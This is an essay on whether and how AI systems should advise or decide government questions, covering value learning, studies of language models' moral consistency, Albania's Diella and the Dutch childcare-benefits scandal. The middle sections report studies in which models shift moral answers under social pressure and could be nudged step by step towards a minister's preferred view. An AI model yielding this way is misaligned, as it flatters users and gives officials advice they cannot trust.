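Suppose a government has to decide whether to close its schools for eight weeks during an epidemic. If it does, its million pupils would lose a total of 8 million weeks of schooling. Closing the schools would prevent 1,000 deaths, mostly among old people, if children pass the disease on easily, and none if they don't. Forecasters put the chance that children pass it on easily at 40 per cent. The minister's health adviser and schools adviser accept these figures, but the health adviser wants to close the schools and the schools adviser wants to keep them open.

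Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, offer a way to describe the disagreement. In their model, prediction supplies the probability P(θ) of each state of the world θ, such as "children spread the disease". Judgement supplies the payoff u(x, θ) of taking action x in that state. The decider then picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(θ) × u(x, θ)

Let w be the number of weeks of schooling that it is worth giving up to prevent one death. Closing is then the better choice if

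0.4 × 1,000 × w > 8,000,000

which means that w has to be above 20,000. The health adviser puts it at 40,000, or about 1,000 school years, and the schools adviser puts it at 10,000.

A better forecast could end this dispute without changing either figure. The health adviser would close the schools if the chance that children spread the disease were above 20 per cent, and the schools adviser would if it were above 80 per cent. If new tests settled the question either way, they would agree. Agrawal and colleagues make a similar point about credit cards. A bank that knows a payment is fraudulent refuses it, but a bank that isn't sure has to decide how much worse it is to approve a fraudulent payment than to turn away an honest customer. But even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle some disagreements. If the schools adviser put w at 5,000, he would keep the schools open even if children certainly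 spread the disease.

In this model, Agrawal and colleagues explicitly assume that only people can judge. Their reason was that, in 2018, AI systems had no way to work out what people value, apart from rudimentary experiments in closed environments. Reward models have since weakened that reason. A system given enough replies to questions about schooling and deaths could probably predict the w that a typical voter would choose. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the same economists say that people exercise judgement when nobody can describe the objective well enough to code it, but a system that learns from examples may not need that description.

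The w that voters would choose may still be different from the w that the minister ought to use.

### From approval to obligation

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from what is the case to what ought to be done without explaining the step. The same complaint applies to training on human approval. If 70 per cent of raters approve of closing the schools, it doesn't follow that the minister ought to close them, and collecting more ratings only adds more facts about the raters.

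The logic is sound, but it applies to people too, since neither adviser can derive w from the forecasts. Most people acquire their values as children, by copying others and being told off, long before they can follow a proof. Hume's point limits what anyone can prove about values, but it leaves open whether a machine can acquire them in a similar way. It also means engineers can't present a system's recommendation as established by the data alone, because they supplied a premise, such as "do what most raters approve of", when they chose the reward.

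A more practical difficulty with training on past decisions is that different values can lead to the same decision. Suppose a government kept its schools open in an earlier epidemic. It may have set w at 10,000, or it may have set it at 40,000 and wrongly believed that children didn't spread the disease. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate someone's values from their mistakes, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, so engineers have to assume something about how people make mistakes. They can also ask officials for their reasons, although officials sometimes come up with those after deciding.

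### The mirror

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, worries that AI systems learn their values from the past. In her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*, she compares these systems to mirrors that reflect what people have already said and done. In her view, moral progress requires people to imagine something better than what they have done so far, and a society guided by these systems is likely to repeat its past.

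Suppose that in earlier epidemics, when deciding whether to close schools, officials never considered that disabled pupils would lose the speech therapy and physiotherapy they receive there. A system trained on their decisions would give that loss no weight. If ministers followed its advice, their decisions would become part of the next system's training data.

But records also contain the views of people who disagreed with most of their contemporaries. In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft proposed that the government set up day schools where boys and girls, rich and poor, would learn together. As with Dales's pollution permits, a model trained on the writing of the time could have learned about her proposal. But most of that writing assumed the opposite, so the model would probably have recommended her plan only if someone had asked it for unusual ideas.

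Reformers also often take a principle that most people accept and apply it to people it had left out. A system could help by flagging inconsistencies, such as a health ministry that counts lost therapy when a hospital closes but not when a school does. It would need no values from outside the record to do this. Vallor's argument is therefore convincing about a system that copies typical past decisions, but less so about one that people use to look for what those decisions missed.

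### Noticing what matters

Aristotle thought a young person could be good at mathematics but still lack practical wisdom, which concerns particular cases and takes years of experience. On his view, a wise adviser sees what matters in a new situation without working it out from a rule. She might read the forecasts about closing schools and notice that some pupils get their only hot meal of the day at school, or that teachers are often the first to report suspected abuse. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that no set of rules could capture what such a person knows. If he was right, engineers can't write that knowledge down as an objective either.

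Researchers may not have to write these values down as rules. Agrawal and colleagues point out that people are good at recognising familiar faces but would struggle to explain the skill as a set of rules, and that machine learning avoids this problem by learning from examples. Researchers can therefore test whether systems have learned to recognise what matters morally.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with people who had no training in philosophy. On 12 dilemmas from earlier research, raters judged four of the models better than people at picking out the morally important features and the other two no worse, even though the researchers had selected the best human answers for the comparison. But published dilemmas usually leave out most of the details that don't matter. When the researchers wrote 12 new cases that buried the important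 features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

A year later, several of the same researchers reached a more hopeful conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight newer models 1,000 short cases with and without distractions, such as an unrelated story or an earlier chat about something else. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. However, the test compares each model only with its own undistracted answers, so a model that overlooked the same feature both times would pass. A language model also wrote the cases, and it may have emphasised the features that language models detect most easily.

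*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes listing the points a good answer should cover. The ordinary answers of three leading models scored between 68 and 72 per cent. When the same models wrote their own marking schemes, they covered 84 to 89 per cent of the points the philosophers had listed. A Llama model with only 8 billion parameters covered 86 per cent, although its ordinary answers scored 54 per cent.

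It's a little suspicious that such a small model did as well as the leading ones. A long list has a good chance of including any given point, and the language model that checked for matches may have accepted loose ones. Still, the gap suggests models can identify considerations they leave out of their advice. A minister would probably do well to ask for a list of everything that matters about closing schools before asking for a recommendation, though the list wouldn't show how much weight to give each item.

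### Whether models' moral judgements stay the same

If the health adviser's w is a value she holds, she should give roughly the same figure if she is asked again next week, if the question is worded differently, or if the minister hopes for a lower one. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' worry, raised earlier that year, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments behind it. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they also noted that models can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. The same model could write a persuasive memo for each adviser, and the minister could not tell from either memo which side the model would take if asked directly what to do.

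Recent models are fairly consistent when a question is simply reworded. A small study, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten dilemmas in two wordings each. Every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict on both wordings at least nine times out of ten. The study also compared the models with one another on 100 cases. All five agreed on 79 of them. On the other 21, which were mostly questions that philosophers also dispute, they agreed about as often as they would by chance. A minister who asked about closing schools could therefore get an answer that stayed the same when she reworded the question but depended on which company's model her department had bought.

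Models' answers change more often with wording when they use a finer scale. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) had models answer dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. In a check with three wordings of each dilemma, a model's most likely answer stayed the same in only 50 to 75 per cent of cases. This doesn't contradict Madur's result, because a model can shift from strongly to slightly favouring closure without changing its yes-or-no verdict. But it does suggest that models are less consistent about how strongly they favour an option than about which option they favour.

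The way an official sets out a question may affect a model's answer more than the exact wording does. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four older models on 2,939 stories from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Trivial edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as changed when the researchers asked the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24 per cent. Having the model explain itself before giving its verdict, instead of afterwards, changed 23 per cent, even though the story was identical. A ministry could therefore change the advice it gets from a model by redesigning the form its officials use to submit questions.

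*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' choices could come from any consistent set of priorities. Suppose a system judges losing schooling worse than losing business, losing business worse than losing privacy, and losing privacy worse than losing schooling. No consistent set of priorities could produce those judgements, so it would make no sense to ask how much the system values schooling.

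The researchers had five models choose the worse of two wrongs, such as a physical injury and a betrayal, and repeated this with wrongs of different severity. In 60 per cent of the sets of choices, a single ranking fitted each choice at least half the time. When the threshold was raised to 90 per cent of the time, only 13 per cent of the sets fitted a ranking, and GPT-5.2 produced most of those. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the contradictions in it, in 26 out of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged all the results, four of the five models seemed to share almost the same ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, but it matched none of the individual results. Studies that report only averages may therefore attribute priorities to models that don't have them.

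The models answered without first reasoning step by step, and Wasson and colleagues note that people's moral choices also change with order and framing. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) looked for contradictions by having models reason within a single school of ethics, such as utilitarianism, and found that the models didn't reliably stay consistent with their earlier answers.

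Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested the effect of social pressure by telling nine mostly older models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the better models changed their answers more often when the pressure was towards the right one. GPT-4o, for example, corrected 21 per cent of its wrong answers when pushed towards the right one, but gave up only 6 per cent of its right answers when pushed towards a wrong one. On moral questions, the nine models changed their answers about 37 per cent of the time on average, whichever way they were pushed.

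This result may not mean that the models are completely unable to tell good moral advice from bad. Before any pressure, their answers matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50 per cent of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. The models may have had no consistent view on these questions, or the questions may have been poor.

Wang and Koch's models were more selective. When someone argued for a position one or two steps from a model's own on the seven-point scale, the model typically moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards it, compared with 7 to 24 per cent when the position was at least four steps away. In a group discussion with three copies of itself, each of the more capable models held out against two opponents if the third copy supported it, but gave in when all three disagreed. People behave similarly. A minister who wants an eight-week closure might therefore move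 a model further by arguing for two weeks, then four, than by arguing for eight at once, although the study didn't test a series of small steps.

To check whether any of this matters in the schools case, an evaluator could ask a system for w in 20 different ways. If the answers run from 25,000 to 45,000, the system is imprecise, but its answers all favour closing. If they run from 8,000 to 45,000, they fall on both sides of the deciding threshold of 20,000, and the system has no settled view that a minister could use. It would be worth giving the two human advisers the same test.

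### Training a system in how to weigh values

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that developers shouldn't try to give a system the right values, because people disagree about values and values have changed a great deal even in recent history. A system aligned with today's values could treat them as final and delay moral progress, a worry close to Vallor's. The researchers would rather teach systems how wise people deal with problems whose answers can't be calculated.

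They describe wisdom as working on two levels. The first consists of strategies for the problem itself, many of them rules of thumb. The health adviser might follow "avoid the worst case", and the schools adviser "don't make children suffer for a risk to adults". The second is metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which helps a person choose between such strategies. It includes recognising what one doesn't know, looking for other people's perspectives and balancing their interests.

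Metacognition could lead the minister to ask whether she has to choose between closing every school and closing none, although it wouldn't show her which rule of thumb is right. Suppose that sending home only the oldest quarter of pupils would prevent 600 of the 1,000 deaths, because teenagers spread the disease more than younger children. With a 40 per cent chance that closing helps, this would prevent 240 deaths on average. Pupils would lose 2 million weeks of schooling, or about 8,300 weeks for each death prevented. Both advisers would prefer this partial closure to keeping every school open, though the health adviser would still rather close them all.

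It's less clear how to train this kind of thinking. Johnson and colleagues point out that ordinary training rewards a system's output, and an output can please a judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest first training a system to recognise when a situation calls for, say, humility, and then training it to act humbly. Another option is to reward the system only when both its strategy and its answer are right. But someone would have to mark the strategy, and a humble tone could fool the marker, as it could Leong's expert raters.

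Johnson and colleagues also consider the possibility that no amount of training will be enough for current language models, just as no amount of conversation would teach a squirrel to talk. That seems too pessimistic, because models that reason at length before answering already check and revise some of their thinking. But in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, four such models changed 19 per cent of their verdicts when the researchers asked the question differently.

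Strategies are not free of values either. One strategy that Johnson and colleagues give as an example is a bias towards inaction, which means not taking any action that would be harmful by any of several conflicting standards. They say a wise system would have to keep this bias in check. In an epidemic, schools stay open until somebody closes them, so a bias towards inaction would favour the schools adviser whatever the right value of w is.

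In the longer term, they hope that people and AI systems will keep adjusting their values together until general principles and judgements about particular cases fit together, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Suppose the schools adviser supports closing schools on icy days, which means pupils lose 25,000 weeks of schooling for each death it prevents. He can't consistently also set w at 10,000, so he has to change his figure, change his mind about icy days, or find a relevant difference between ice and disease. A system could help just by finding such conflicts, without knowing how he should resolve them.

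### What people would want after reflection

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed an aim he called coherent extrapolated volition. An extremely capable AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act on the wishes that people turned out to share. Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that could reshape the world, but an adviser could apply the same idea on a smaller scale by estimating the w that the public would choose after thinking it through. This would answer Vallor's objection in principle, since reflection can lead people away from their past values.

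The usual objection is that reflection may not lead everyone to the same conclusions. More knowledge would settle whether children spread the disease. More thought might bring the two advisers closer, to 30,000 and 15,000 weeks, but with the chance still at 40 per cent they would give the minister the same conflicting advice. Professional philosophers have thought about such questions for longer than most people, and in a 2020 survey they split roughly into thirds between theories based on duties, consequences and virtues. This is only weak evidence about ideal reflection, because philosophers don't have unlimited knowledge or time. The result could also depend on which arguments people heard first, and then there would be several answers to what they "would" want.

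Yudkowsky wanted the system to hold back where people's wishes conflicted. Holding back is sensible for a machine that might otherwise remake the world against the wishes of half its inhabitants. But a government that holds back in an epidemic leaves the schools open, which is again the outcome the schools adviser wanted.

Training such an adviser would also be difficult, because nobody can observe what people would want after ideal reflection, so engineers have no correct answers to train it on. They could train it to predict something more modest, such as what ordinary people conclude after several weekends of hearing evidence and arguing in a citizens' assembly. If ten assemblies received the same forecasts and all set w above 20,000, the minister would have a good reason to close the schools. If five set it above 20,000 and five below, a system trained on their conclusions ought to report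 that they were split.

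## Deciding what the system may decide

Suppose a system trained on citizens' assemblies correctly predicts that all ten would close the schools. A minister who follows its advice can lose her seat, and parents can take her to court. If the system closed the schools by itself, a parent might agree that it had chosen well and still ask who had put the system in charge, and making its predictions more accurate wouldn't answer that.

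### Being right and having authority

Legitimacy is a relation between a decision-maker and the people it binds, so examining the decisions alone can't establish it. An elected parliament and a military junta could pass the same income tax, but only the parliament would have the right to collect it. The tests described earlier examine a system's outputs, so a perfect score would be a good reason to listen to the system but wouldn't oblige anyone to obey it.

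The philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them. But he thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. If only university graduates could vote, they might know more on average but share a bias nobody had noticed. Language models raise the same concern, since private companies choose their training data and several models lean left on questions that divide Americans.

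Estlund thinks the quality of decisions matters too. Tossing a coin would treat everyone equally, but he expects a democracy to make better decisions than that.

John Danaher, of the University of Galway, extended the argument to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Algocracy means rule by algorithm, and Danaher worries that it will come about through officials who keep their jobs but increasingly do what an algorithm recommends, because it usually gets better results. If nobody can follow how it reached a recommendation, people lose the chance to take part in the decision or dispute the reasons for it, and Danaher thinks a legitimate procedure has to offer that chance. He doubts there is an easy solution, because banning the algorithms would mean worse decisions and human reviewers may be unable to keep up with them.

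Hardly anyone follows the reasoning behind today's tax code either, but a taxpayer can hire an accountant who does, and a judge can make the tax office explain itself. The AI Economist's designers conceded that nobody could explain its tax schedules intuitively, so taxpayers couldn't hire an accountant who understood the reasoning behind them.

### Arguments for obeying a machine

Jason Brennan, another philosopher, argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent decisions. A defendant could object to a jury that had slept through the trial, even if the court had picked the jurors properly. By the same argument, if a system had proved better than ministers at deciding when to close schools, a government that ignored it would wrong everyone who suffered from the government's mistakes, and citizens would owe it to one another to use the best method available.

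This establishes a duty to consult the system. A duty to obey it is harder to establish, because a minister can read the recommendation, depart from it when she has good reasons, and publish those reasons. If her departures made the results worse on average, Brennan's argument would count against her. But someone would have to show that they did, and evaluators can collect that evidence about bus routes but not about wars.

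Citizens could also authorise a machine to make decisions. Since 1997 an unelected committee at the Bank of England has set British interest rates. The government chooses the inflation target, and Parliament can take the power back. A parliament could pass a similar law for an AI system, and the players in the Democratic AI experiments did something like this on a small scale when they voted for a payout rule. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, which suggests that such a law could find supporters.

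Authorisation seems a good answer to Estlund's question, provided that people can withdraw it. Members of Parliament can question the Bank's governor, and plenty of other economists could do his job. If a pensions ministry handed its decisions to a machine and let its experts go, parliament could repeal the law that authorised this but might have nobody left to take over.

### Albania's AI minister

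In September 2025 Albania appeared to have authorised an AI system to make government decisions. Edi Rama, the prime minister, announced that Diella, an avatar that answered questions on the government's website, would join his cabinet. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award every public tender in which the government hires private companies, and that Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Rama made a serious argument for this in an interview that ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes. He called Albania a country of cousins, where it's hard to keep dealings fair, and pointed out that technology has no friends and doesn't fear reprisals.

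A year later it was still unclear what Diella did in tenders, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. It seems unlikely that a system at that stage could have awarded anything. Diella had no staff or budget. The national information agency, AKSHI, built and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

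Meanwhile, prosecutors accused managers at AKSHI of rigging tenders for a criminal group that won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. They charged the agency's director, who went under house arrest. ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella's platform in the alleged scheme. Even so, the case weakens Rama's argument, because although a machine can't take a bribe, the people who write its specifications can, and they could favour a particular bidder without handling any tenders themselves.

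The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses, has sued for €1 million. She says she agreed to play an assistant on a website, not a minister. A court in Tirana refused her request to suspend Diella immediately but let the case continue.

Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers raised a similar objection about public power. They asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of two presidential decrees that made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority because it had no jurisdiction over decrees of this kind and the lawmakers lacked standing, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) explains. The decrees remain in force. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja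 rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

The government's win was more limited than it looked, because the court's full reasons, published on 9 November, described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that responsibility stays with whichever body or official legally holds the power, and that institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data. Diella therefore legally decides nothing, but a company that loses a tender would still need to know which official to challenge, and a year after the appointment the government hadn't named one.

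Rama has since become more cautious. When presenting a new model for centralised procurement, he announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he also said that anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand, contrary to the original idea.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

A system's official title can be a poor guide to its effect on people. Albania gave a system a title but very little to do, while an untitled system in the Netherlands played a part in ruining thousands of families.

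From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit. Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) how the model learned from earlier applications and passed the highest-scoring applications to officials for checking. Its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The officials weren't told why an application had scored highly.

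How much parents then had to repay depended on a rule unrelated to the model. Parents had to pay part of their childcare bill themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax office demanded the whole year's benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 and had no receipt for the last €300 of its own share could owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this harsh reading of the law until October 2019. The tax office also refused payment plans to many parents because it had wrongly classed them as fraudulent or grossly negligent.

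The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. Statistics Netherlands counted over 2,000 children from affected families who had been taken into care, though it couldn't establish that the debts were the cause. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

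Suppose 20 per cent of all families make a small paperwork mistake, and the office checks 5 per cent of Dutch families and 10 per cent of the others. Then 1 per cent of Dutch families lose a year's benefit and 2 per cent of the others do, although both groups are equally careful. A fair model would remove that difference, but it would still leave families in both groups with debts they couldn't pay, because the rule punished a missing receipt as severely as fraud.

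The model selected only some of the victims. Investigators also picked out childcare agencies they suspected of fraud and stopped payments to the agencies' clients, including about 300 families who had used one agency in Eindhoven. So it's wrong to blame the whole scandal on an algorithm. The model's main role was to select which parents would be subjected to an unjust rule, and parents couldn't see how it chose them.

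That secrecy made the decisions hard to contest. When some parents asked for their files, they received pages of blacked-out text. *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) describes a second Dutch system, SyRI, which looked for welfare fraud using indicators that the government kept secret until a court struck the system down in 2020. The paper also notes that only 5 per cent of the AI systems that Dutch public bodies reported to auditors appear in the public register, and people can't appeal against the use of a system they don't know about.

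### What human review achieves

The usual remedy is to have a person check what the machine recommends. Tavares, for example, writes that human judgement must always guide final decisions. But the Dutch tax office had human reviewers all along, so such a check is not always enough.

People tend to trust a machine's answer too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to flag a problem, students who had the aid noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one.

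Experience reduces the risk of being misled by an AI system's wrong advice, but not enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 on 27 radiologists who read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was right, the most experienced group was correct 82 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, that group was correct 46 per cent of the time, and the least experienced group 20 per cent.

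The bias toward accepting advice may not be specific to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and reported in 2023 that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. Review is a weak safeguard if reviewers defer to any adviser, human or machine.

In 2014 Polish job centres began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The figure alone doesn't prove they deferred too much, because the algorithm might have been right in the rest. A government can test for this by mixing cases with known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to scans of harmless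 bags.

Even alert reviewers can make things worse. Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of those errors but also overturns 30 of the 950 correct decisions. That leaves 60 wrong decisions instead of 50.

In 2022 Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame for mistakes to the clerks who fail to catch them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before an elected or public body approves the algorithm.

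Green's argument is convincing for clerks who check a stream of recommendations. Appeals are different because the person affected chooses which decisions to reopen and often knows something missing from the file, as the woman in the Robodebt example did. An appeal also gives her a hearing from someone who can change the result, which matters for legitimacy even when the original decision was correct. But a right of appeal does her little good if the tax office hides its reasons and collects the money while she waits.

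### Four questions for assigning a role

A government can choose among the three roles (setting a narrow rule, advising and deciding) by asking four questions about the decision:

1. Can the government undo it, including the harm that a mistake would cause?
2. Do results arrive soon enough to correct a bad rule before it hurts many people?
3. Do people broadly agree on the aim?
4. Can those affected find out about the decision and contest it?

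If any answer is a clear no, the system should only advise. Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because fast feedback could then make up for permanent damage, as it could with a decision to go to war.

If all four answers are favourable, the system can set a narrow rule within limits that elected representatives have fixed. It should get wider power to decide, if at all, only after it has a good record with the narrow rule, and then only under a law that names a responsible official and expires unless parliament renews it. Albania could try this with contracts for printer paper, where the cheapest valid bid wins and losers can appeal before anyone signs. A motorway contract would fail the second question, because bad concrete may take years to crack.

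| Question | Border testing | Income tax rates | Declaration of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be undone? | Yes, the next day | Partly, at the next budget | No |
| How soon do results arrive? | Within two days | After a year or more | Some at once, others after decades |
| Do people agree on the aim? | Mostly | No | Seldom |
| Can those affected contest it? | Yes, with a second test | Yes, mainly through elections | Hardly |
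| Role | Narrow rule | Adviser | Adviser |

The narrow rule is justified for border testing only while the stakes stay as low as they were in Greece. If the system chose which travellers to turn away, and not just which to test, a mistake could separate a family for months, and a second test wouldn't put that right. Grey-listing a country, which trades infections against tourist income, fails the third question, so Greece was right to leave that decision to people.

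Parliament has to choose the income tax schedule because people disagree about the tax's aims, and that reason alone is enough. A system can estimate what each schedule would do to incomes and revenue. It could also make some smaller tax decisions itself. Employers deduct tax from wages every month according to an estimate of the year's bill, and a system could adjust these estimates to keep later refunds and extra payments small. Nobody wants the wrong amount deducted, any error comes to light within a year, and the taxpayer can have it corrected.

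The Dutch case shows why the first question has to cover the harm from mistakes, even for a task that looks just as routine, such as choosing which tax returns to audit. A wrongly chosen audit is mostly a nuisance when a taxpayer who makes an honest mistake owes only the missing sum and a little interest. But if a family can lose their home over such a mistake, the government should change the penalty before it lets an AI system choose whom to audit.

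A declaration of war does badly on all four questions. The people it affects most include soldiers who may die before they can challenge it in court or at an election, and foreigners who have no vote. A system can still help by forecasting casualties or listing what a plan leaves out. But ministers should record their own view before they read its recommendation, and give parliament reasons that don't depend on the system's authority.

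A leader may have only a few minutes to respond to a report of incoming missiles. Nobody could catch a false alarm in that time, so the short deadline is a stronger reason to build forces that can survive an attack and reply later than to hand the decision to a machine, though some people will argue that only a machine is fast enough. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement doesn't settle how far a president with four minutes to decide would question the information on the screen.
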